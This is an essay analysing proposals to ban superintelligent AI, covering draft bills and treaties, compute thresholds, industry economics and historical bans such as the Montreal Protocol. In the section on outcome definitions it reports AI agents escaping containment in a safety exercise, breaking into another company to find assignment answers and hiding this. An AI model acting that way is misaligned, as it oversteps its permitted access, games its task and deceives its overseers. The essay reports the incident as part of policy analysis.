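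OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign the declaration, and the mine campaign had no real equivalent to this. A coalition of states can apparently get promises directly from companies whose government refuses to join. The promises are voluntary, and the companies would have been much less likely to sign a prohibition on their main goal. The group also includes Japan and the Netherlands, two important suppliers of chipmaking equipment, but the declaration does not mention chips.

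Britain is trying a different route. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would negotiate during its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. It has four parts:

- People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
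- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks.
- AI must serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of malicious users.

Burnham has warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but has not proposed a prohibition. The first part could still amount to a prohibition if governments made it binding and enforced it strictly.

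The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia and works by consensus. The Manchester Compact would therefore start with the countries that matter most, but each of them could weaken it. The mine campaigners left the CCW to escape this problem. Britain also wants international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Des Browne proposed the opposite order, with a British ban first and a coalition afterward. The history of the mine treaty supports Browne's approach, because Belgium and others banned mines at home before they asked other countries to.

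## Prohibiting a level of capability inside a thriving industry

If Britain banned superintelligence before looking for allies, as Browne proposes, Parliament would have to say exactly what companies may not build. This was easier for Belgium when it banned antipersonnel mines in 1995, because anyone can recognize one. Earlier preemptive bans also covered an object or an act that few people earned a living from. The blinding laser that the Pentagon canceled was a $275 million program, and no clinic had ever produced a cloned baby for a customer. A superintelligence ban would halt a valuable and widely used technology partway through its development, at a level of ability that nobody can yet measure. Critics emphasize this difference more than any other.

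Drafters have tried three ways of defining the prohibited level of capability. They can describe the outcome, a system that surpasses people. They can list traits that should appear earlier, such as the ability to improve AI. Or they can limit an input, the computing used to train a model. The texts written so far mostly combine these.

### Describing the outcome

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The other covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

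The first definition sets a much lower bar than the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is aimed at AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. A model that programs, translates and answers medical questions as well as a trained person arguably already matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. A court would have to decide which humans and which tasks count.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and that Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced it. The bill covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, a definition that avoids comparing machines with people. It would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek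 a global ban. Bills that individual members introduce without government backing very rarely become law.

Sobel's definition is closer to what advocates fear, and a regulator could test parts of it, for instance by checking whether a model can break into a government network. But a good hacking tool might meet the definition while being far from superintelligent, and the security firms that defend those networks use such tools to find weaknesses before attackers do.

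MIRI's first draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published online with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It defines superintelligence by the narrowest outcome of the three, as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition would cover almost no lawful work, but nobody could safely run the test that settles whether a system qualifies.

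An outcome is generally a poor warning line, because a developer can only forecast what a model will be able to do until it has trained the model. Testing a finished model is also risky. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. Those agents were far from superintelligent. If advocates are right about the danger, a regulator who waits for test results on a superintelligent system will get them too late.

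An outcome clause is still useful because it covers methods that nobody has invented yet, as the purpose clause of the Biological Weapons Convention covers new germs. The draft treaty ties this clause to numerical limits that inspectors can check. Any unauthorized development that breaks those limits "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to prove what a developer intended, a requirement that weakens the laser protocol.

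### Listing the warning signs

The American bill also prohibits systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. According to Reason, the first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the traits also include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and the systems' ability to modify their own functions.

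Precursors have an advantage over outcomes because they should appear earlier, while people can still control the system. Developers can test for many of them, and outsiders can sometimes estimate them. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, as Reason reports.

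Companies have already crossed several of these lines. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason argues that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. That seems right about the text as quoted. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but under the bill a company could hardly sell a medical research model that also speeds up AI research.

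Other traits would cover even less capable systems. Poker programs have bluffed professional players for years, which is a way of deceiving humans. A spam filter that retrains itself on new messages modifies its own functions, at least loosely. A chemistry assistant that explains a reaction to a student might also explain it to a weapon maker. Regulators could exclude trivial cases by requiring a certain degree of each trait, but they would need a measure of deception or self-modification, and researchers have not agreed on one.

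The bill covers possessing and funding these systems as well as developing and deploying them, so anyone who had downloaded a capable model could be at legal risk. Reason adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the penalties go up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

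Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. But when an interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term once without defining it. A drafter could require a person to approve each change that an AI system makes to its successor. But an engineer who approves thousands of changes a day has very little control over them, which is the same problem that arises with human control of weapons.

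Some people who want strict regulation oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023 and would consider a pause of several years. But he objects to a prohibition that is both permanent and unilateral in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026).

### Counting the computing

A limit on training compute is the only one of the three lines that a developer can see coming. Before a training run starts, the company has to choose the size of the model and the amount of data, and these largely determine the computing. For the language models in common use, a good approximation is

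*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters), and *D* the number of word fragments, or tokens, in the training data. Inspectors can check the answer against the number of chips and the hours they run.

Both MIRI drafts ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require supervision from 10²² FLOP upward. Three made-up examples show how the rule would work.

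| Parameters | Tokens | Approximate compute | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²¹ | Free of oversight |
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Needs advance approval |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

In the first draft, a developer in the middle band would report the run beforehand, hand over the training code and give officials supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period without limit. It could also halt a run that showed worrying abilities. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of a finished model, and every model that existed before the treaty counts as finished. Otherwise companies could keep improving the models they already have. Article IV applies this ceiling to each run, so drafters would still have to decide how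 to treat ten permitted runs in a row.

The limit would let people keep using DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that anyone can download, but it is low enough to rule out training new models on that scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the two took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively. They concede that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they chose a cautious limit because setting it too high could be disastrous.

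A limit on computing also restricts research that has little to do with superintelligence. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training it again would be illegal. The first draft allows exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, but researchers might wait a long time for one. Exceptions need a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the agency's head must consider the activity safe.

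American bills that would supervise large models without banning them set higher thresholds. Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation, describes a Senate bill that counts a system as advanced if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though the energy secretary could propose a different definition for Congress to approve. Another draft, which Anthropic reportedly wrote, starts at 10²⁵. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that this bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds, because as chips get cheaper, smaller companies can afford training runs that only the leaders could before.

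### How a fixed limit erodes

As chips get cheaper, more companies can reach a fixed compute limit, and better algorithms let them train more dangerous models without exceeding it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, a run of size *C* *t* years from now will match a run of *C* × *r*ᵗ today. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls to about a third each year, so *r* is about 3. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would match a run of 3⁴ × 10²⁴ FLOP today, or about 8 × 10²⁵.

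That estimate predates the acceleration of 2026. If algorithmic progress has sped up as much as METR thinks progress in Anthropic's models has, each year now brings what used to take two, and *r* rises from 3 to 9. This conversion is rough because METR measured how well one company's models perform tasks, and part of the improvement may come from additional chips. Nine is therefore a plausible fast case rather than a measured rate. The table also includes an invented slow case, in which a treaty's restrictions on research mostly work.

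| Yearly improvement (*r*) | After four years, a 10²⁴ run matches this today | Limit that would hold ability constant | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 18 years |
| 3 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 9 | 6.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 years |

The third column is the most awkward for a treaty. At the older rate of progress, the ban's threshold would have to fall within four years almost to the level where supervision now begins. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP but only nine days to reach the lowered limit, so the treaty would also have to reduce the number of unmonitored chips. In the fast case, a single H100 could exceed the lowered limit in under two days, and no inspectorate could find every H100.

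The first draft lets the agency's head change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless a majority of the council approves it. This procedure is fast enough to keep up with research, but governments would be accepting limits without knowing how they might later change, and companies could not plan investments around them.

Even a falling limit would miss some improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a future in which AI takes over AI research. Progress could then come from better architectures, training methods, data and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools or work in teams. None of these requires new chips, so chip production would not limit this progress. Scaffolding and better prompting leave a model's parameters unchanged, so they add nothing to its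 training compute. A limit on computing therefore needs accompanying restrictions on research, with some version of the outcome clause as a backstop to both.

### The money at stake

More than a billion people use AI, and the companies that make it are growing fast. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, November 19.

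A ban would reduce expected growth but would not wipe out these sums. Under the MIRI drafts, companies could keep selling their existing models, and an accountant or programmer who relies on one would notice nothing at first. Anthropic's quarterly revenue, annualized, is $68 billion. Its first-day value was about 26 times that figure, and its spending commitments are about 13 times. Investors paid that much because they expect much larger sales later, and at least some of those sales depend on more capable models. If governments froze the technology, the company would still owe money for the computing it had ordered to train those models.

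Nobody knows how much of the expected growth requires superintelligence. Advocates of a ban can reasonably argue that businesses have hardly begun to use existing AI, and that most of the profit will come from using it. But if that turned out to be wrong, shareholders and lenders would bear the losses. They now include ordinary savers as well as venture capitalists, which gives many voters a stake in the industry.

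Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial abilities, ending the American lead, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They think a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify all of this. Many people would agree if they accepted that the risk was that high.

Some people in the industry support restrictions. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the American bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have asked for more government oversight, though that is much weaker than a ban on what they are trying to build.

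### How governments phased out a profitable product

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which led to the end of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is the best counterexample to the claim that governments never give up a profitable technology. Industries far larger than the CFC business depended on these chemicals to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, make insulating foam and clean electronic parts.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but production for other uses grew. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring.

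Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and halve it by 1999, and gave developing countries ten more years. Later amendments turned the cut into a full phaseout, which industrial countries largely completed by 1996. Every UN member had joined by 2009, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

In 1987 nobody sold a good replacement for CFCs in refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. But chemists already knew which molecules to try, and DuPont said it could have products ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The Montreal Protocol created that market, and consumers could still buy refrigerators. Electronics firms often found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Some of the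 replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and provided for bans on products containing them. A country that exported refrigerators or cars with air conditioning risked losing its customers if it stayed out. South Korea joined in 1992. Richer members also set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay to switch away from CFCs, and China and India joined within two years.

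DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had resisted controls for more than a decade, but in 1986 it endorsed international limits. American producers expected their government to regulate them under existing law, and preferred a treaty that would also bind European competitors. DuPont still opposed a phaseout in early March 1988. Later that month a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere too, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It may also have expected to profit from selling the replacements, and CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue anyway.

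The protocol is also a precedent for a limit that can change over time. Members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds those who voted against it. Governments accepted this because each adjustment dealt with known chemicals and a measured harm. A vote to lower a compute limit would be based on much weaker evidence.

### What AI has and lacks

The Montreal Protocol was not preemptive, because industry had sold CFCs for more than fifty years and instruments had recorded damage to the ozone layer before anyone signed it. No instrument measures how close a model is to escaping control. Halving CFC production did some good on its own, so governments could start with a partial cut and assess the results. Halting AI development partway to superintelligence would help only if no developer later went further.

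AI has no good equivalent of a new refrigerant either. The closest is weaker AI that people can control, which would satisfy many customers but not those who want superintelligence for what weaker systems cannot do, such as curing a disease that no researcher has been able to cure. A safe superintelligence would be a substitute, but no one knows how to build one, whereas DuPont's chemists had a list of candidate refrigerants.

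Trade measures look more promising because so few suppliers make advanced chips, though the United States could retaliate against allies that used such measures. Anthropic and OpenAI sell almost nothing but AI, so a ban would threaten far more of their business than the 2 percent of DuPont's that came from CFCs. Google and Microsoft have large older businesses and could easily survive a freeze. They might even welcome one that stopped younger rivals from overtaking them, much as DuPont wanted CFC limits to apply to its European competitors.

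Casar told reporters that some people in the tech industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call. The Sanders bill would also require the new AI department to work with the State Department on an international ban. American chemical companies made nearly the same complaint in the 1980s, and it ended up helping the treaty, because they could avoid a one-sided rule by extending it to everyone. But DuPont believed that regulation at home was coming, while Cappelletti gives the Sanders bill long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, so AI companies have had little reason so far to prefer a treaty.

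### Jet engines in 1920

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has compared a ban on superintelligence with banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody had built a jet engine then, and the first jet aircraft did not fly until 1939, so lawmakers could not have described the machine or its faults. The ban would probably have restricted research on metals and turbines instead, and might have prevented cheap long-distance travel. Engineers later made jets very safe by building them, studying the crashes and correcting the design.

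This objection is strong against the precursor lists, which do restrict related work because nobody knows which methods will lead to superintelligence. It is weaker against a limit on computing, which can be set without describing the finished machine. The comparison with jets also assumes that people can learn from failures. Investigators can examine the wreck after a jet crashes, but advocates of a ban expect that nobody would be left to investigate a failed superintelligence.

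LeCun's choice of 1920 implies that about two decades remain. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research. If they are even roughly right, the comparable year is closer to 1938.

Advocates mainly reply that waiting for a clearer picture makes a ban harder to achieve. Scher and colleagues argue that delay makes it more likely that AI will rapidly improve AI in feedback loops, that chips will spread to more owners, and that the supply chain will lose the bottlenecks inspectors would rely on. The erosion of compute limits also supports acting early, as do the industry's spending commitments, because every data center adds lenders and workers who would lose from a freeze.

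Jet engines support that reply better than LeCun may have intended. In 1920 no company would have lost a sale to a ban, and governments might have signed one without much thought, as they did in 1899 when they banned bombing from balloons. By the summer of 1944 Germany and Britain both had jet fighters in combat, and neither would have considered a ban. Superintelligence does not exist yet, as the jet engine did not in 1920, but the companies pursuing it already have customers, shareholders and the attention of governments that want to stay ahead.

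## How much the historical cases can prove

LeCun's example of the jet engine and the campaigners' example of the blinding laser are each a single case, and anyone with a firm view on superintelligence can find one that supports it. A longer list would be better evidence only if its compiler chose the cases fairly and judged each one correctly, both of which are hard to do.

### Four ways to misread the record

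Campaigners naturally cite the bans that held. Human Rights Watch based its 2015 case against autonomous weapons on the laser protocol. It did not base it on the 1899 declaration against bombing from balloons, which was also preemptive and concerned a far more important kind of warfare. Someone who knew only the campaigners' examples would think that preemptive bans usually work.

A ban can also get credit for something that would have happened anyway. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg counts the environmental modification convention among the more successful bans, but notes that the technology was limited and unreliable. Measuring the convention's effect would require knowing how many governments would have built weather weapons without it, and possibly none would have.

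Some violations stay hidden for years. In 1985 a historian could reasonably have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the Soviet program's first senior defector did not come forward until 1989. Investigators can hardly prove that no secret program exists, so the number of bans that seem unbroken is an upper limit on the number that actually are unbroken.

Verdicts also change with time. When the balloon declaration expired after five years, no party was known to have broken it. By 1945 it looked like a complete failure. Some scholars now see it as the start of the rules on bombing that governments adopted in 1977. Each verdict was reasonable at the time, so any table that marks bans as successes or failures partly reflects when it was made.

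### Maas's list of paths not taken

The choice of cases can make restraint look rarer than it was, as well as more common. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember dangerous new weapons and broken treaties, while technologies that nobody built get little attention. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when its developers stopped for other reasons.

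To correct for this, Maas has been collecting cases in which people delayed, declined or abandoned a technology. In online comments, he said he had about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more investigation. In his essay, he gives six reasons for long delays.

| What held the technology back | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle, which sped up weaving, arrived in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years |
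| Doubt about the law | Investors avoided mechanized sawmills in England for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them |
| Taste | American drivers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine than electric ones |
| A government's decision | Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years |
| Infighting | Officials' quarrels slowed India's nuclear weapons program |
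| Earlier investment elsewhere | Money and hardware went to other kinds of AI, which may have delayed neural networks by decades |

None of these was an agreement between rival governments, so they are weak evidence about a treaty. Maas's examples of deliberate abandonment are more relevant. Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered also ended without a bomb.

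The abandoned nuclear programs are the strongest evidence on the list, because everyone knew that nuclear weapons worked and made their owners powerful. But several of the governments that abandoned their programs could rely on an ally that kept its nuclear weapons. Under a superintelligence ban, no government would have an ally with superintelligence.

Other entries need correcting. Maas writes that treaties ended the weather control programs of the Vietnam era. But the American rainmaking flights stopped almost five years before countries began signing the environmental modification convention, so that treaty cannot have ended them.

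Maas says his ratings of how strong each case of restraint was, and how well it would transfer to advanced AI, are subjective. He also says that the history offers no reliable blueprint. Governments and companies found it easier to hold back when a technology would take a long time to build and produce nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas thinks these conditions are weak or absent in AI. He regards restraint as a backup strategy that deserves study, but allows that it may prove undesirable.

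A reader of the essay, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, objected that it did not distinguish restraint from poor technology. He thought it very implausible that ideas about masculinity had defeated the electric car, and noted that batteries became about five times better at storing energy between 1990 and 2020. Another reader replied that the two explanations overlap, since more demand for electric cars would have brought more investment in batteries. That is possible, but the technical explanation is much simpler, because early batteries were very heavy for the energy they held. If Gietelink Oldenziel is right about many of the 160 candidates, the list mostly records good engineering judgment rather than restraint. Under either explanation, the electric car is not a precedent for a ban, because nobody prohibited it.

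### Technologies that were tempting

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to exclude technologies that nobody had much reason to want. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or risks to others. The group has investigated three cases in detail, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what each cost.

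| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to limit global warming | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Politics, local protests that became national movements, and accidents |
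| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but little credit for benefits |

These cases are better evidence than weather weapons that people sometimes turn down something valuable. From the cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa concluded that social norms can strongly deter people, especially when enforceable rules back them. He also thought that scientists have unusual influence while a technology is new.

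Korzekwa's main reason for doubting the comparison with AI is that society had more to gain from the earlier technologies than any company did. Society as a whole might gain trillions of dollars from a cooler planet, but no company could collect most of that money. A drug company that finished its vaccine a month earlier would have saved many lives without necessarily earning much more. AI companies already collect large sums from their customers, so they have a more direct incentive.

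None of the three cases depended on a preemptive treaty, either. Italy banned nuclear power while France built it. The 2023 AI Impacts article *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that national rules can still slow a technology worldwide, because most innovation happens in a few places and seldom moves elsewhere when regulation suppresses it. Countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970.

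This argument is plausible for nuclear power but weaker for AI, because American and Chinese companies are both close to the frontier. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies could continue their own research. Korzekwa adds that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, controlling AI as successfully as nuclear power would not be enough.

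### Why a success rate can mislead

Suppose a historian sorts eight hypothetical bans by how valuable each technology looked when governments banned it.

| Value of the technology | Bans | Successes | Success rate | Cautious estimate for the next ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 5 | 83% | 75% |
| High | 2 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| All | 8 | 5 | 63% | 60% |

Five of the eight bans succeeded, but all five were among the six that covered technologies few people wanted. The two failures are more relevant to proposals to ban another high-value technology.

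Two failed bans do not prove that the next one will fail. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that both fail is (1 − *p*)². That is 25 percent when *p* is 50 percent, and still about 6 percent when *p* is 75 percent.

The last column uses a standard correction for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which gives 25 percent for the high-value bans, with no successes in two attempts. The formula assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the historian looked at any cases. Changing the verdict on one of the two high-value bans would double the estimate to 50 percent.

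The eight cases do not even firmly establish that value matters. If the three failures were random, there would still be about an 11 percent chance (3/8 × 2/7) that they included both bans on high-value technologies. Records of why officials acted, such as the National Security Council papers on germ weapons, are better evidence on this point, and one such file can reveal more about motives than several more cases.

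### Feasible, valuable and forgone

People on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about AI, have argued over whether any preemptive ban covered a technology that was both feasible and worth having. One contributor's list of things governments had banned before anyone did them included human cloning, nuclear weapons on the seabed and in space, military bases on the Moon, mining in Antarctica, missiles that fly to their targets through low orbit, and, with some doubt, blinding lasers.

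Another participant replied that a crime needs means, motive and opportunity, and that at least one seemed to be missing from every example. A ban on demolishing the pyramids of Giza would hold too, because the work would be hard and thankless. The first contributor thought Antarctic mining, blinding lasers and orbital missiles came closer to passing the test. Skeptics answered that submarines could deliver nuclear weapons better than orbital missiles, and that soldiers could shoot people instead of blinding them. One said the treaties on orbital weapons existed only because generals did not want the weapons.

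The three candidates fare differently on inspection:

- **Orbital missiles.** The Soviet Union kept some in service from 1969 to 1983. They were feasible and had some value, but a ban on them was not preemptive.
- **Antarctic mining.** Governments agreed on rules for mining in 1988, then dropped them and banned it in 1991. No company was ready to mine there at a profit.
- **Blinding lasers.** Working versions existed, which makes this the best of the three, although nobody expected the lasers to decide a war.

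The skeptics were too dismissive of the lasers, but they were right that nothing on the list was both ready to use and extremely valuable. The AI Impacts cases involve far more value but no preemptive treaty. Neither list contains an example of rival governments agreeing in advance to give up a feasible technology they thought would make them much richer or stronger. The contributor who posted the first list had not claimed that it contained one, and wrote that finding none would itself be interesting.

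### Possible, likely or well designed

The usefulness of a precedent depends on what it is used to prove. One good example is enough to show that something is possible. The laser protocol shows that governments can ban a working weapon before it is widely used, but it does not show that they would give up a decisive one.

Showing that a ban is likely to succeed takes a fair sample of similar cases, which nobody has. The best available substitute is to look for patterns. Sandberg suggests that bans can work in these conditions:

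1. The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
2. Few people want it.
3. One authority makes and enforces the decision.

Superintelligence currently meets the first condition, because training requires large data centers, but not the other two. Sandberg also notes that none of the bans he examined was watertight.

Precedents are most useful for designing a treaty, because drafters can learn from failures as well as successes. Scher and colleagues use them this way, matching articles of their draft treaty to older texts. They cite the opening article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for stating the parties' main commitment. They also cite the laser protocol, but note that its wording is not designed to stop everyone everywhere from testing a weapon or making one by accident, both of which a superintelligence treaty would have to prevent.

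Drafters can also learn from failed plans, even without knowing how often bans succeed. After the Second World War, diplomats proposed that countries hand dangerous nuclear work to an international organization, but the plans failed. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), one lesson Boudreaux and colleagues draw for AI is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

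### The technology completion conjecture

Some people think that even a well-designed ban can only postpone a technology. The best-known version of this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposed that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

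The conjecture is narrower than the saying that whatever can be built will be built. It sets no date and covers only important capabilities, and Bostrom says that people may obtain a capability and never use it. The definition in EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* omits the words "important" and "basic" and extends the claim to every capability that physics allows. Sandberg points out that this broader claim cannot be strictly true, because a civilization with finite time and resources could not build every possible machine.

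Bostrom argues that neglected technologies get easier to develop as general knowledge and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. People may also reach the same capability by another route, as researchers did when they made stem cells without cloned embryos.

He also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve even with endless effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continued. A permanent and successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Rejecting such a ban because the conjecture is true would therefore assume what is in dispute.

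Historical cases cannot prove that a technology can be prevented permanently, because someone can always argue that it has only been delayed. AI Impacts notes that most of the evidence covers worldwide pauses of about 50 years. It considers this evidence useful for judging a pause of 100 years but not one of 1,000.

Bostrom's conjecture is a serious objection to the permanent ban in the Sanders bill, but not to the conditional one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bostrom says the results of new capabilities may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. If researchers used a delay to learn how to control superintelligence, the delay could be worthwhile even if somebody eventually built superintelligence.

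The history of lost inventions adds a reason to act before a technology exists. *Technically Lost*, an essay from Maas's later series on technological contingency, looks for inventions that people lost and never recovered or equaled. It lists only one, an early electronic music machine called the Electronium. Skills can fade faster than that suggests. American weapons makers forgot how to produce FOGBANK, a secret material in nuclear warheads, but worked it out again in the 2000s. Knowing that something once worked makes it easier to build again, which would be a problem for a ban that came after the first superintelligence.

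### Whether a failed ban helps the next one

Scholars writing in *International Affairs* in 2025 argue that early bans are useful even when they fail. They would judge each ban both by whether it restrained the weapon and by whether later negotiators could build on it. The 1868 declaration on exploding bullets did not cover dum-dum bullets, but it gave delegates in 1899 a reason to ban them too. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the 1923 rules on air warfare, which were never adopted, as customary law when it judged the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

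The examples show that lawyers reuse old texts. It is harder to show that the old texts made later agreements more likely, since the destruction of cities in the Second World War might have led governments to adopt the 1977 rules even without the 1899 text. The scholars also chose only three cases. Their argument is most convincing for bullets, where the later ban came soon after the earlier one and delegates explicitly connected the two.

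How much this helps with superintelligence depends on what fails. If governments negotiate next year and fail to agree, their successors can reuse the definitions, inspection plans and contacts between officials. Even a rejected proposal can make the next one seem less strange, as Zaidi and Dafoe have argued about the nuclear plans of the 1940s. But each attempt takes time, and nobody knows how many attempts governments would get.

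If advocates are right about the danger and a treaty in force failed to stop a superintelligence, nobody would be left to write a better treaty. An early failure would therefore be useful only if it happened before a superintelligence existed.
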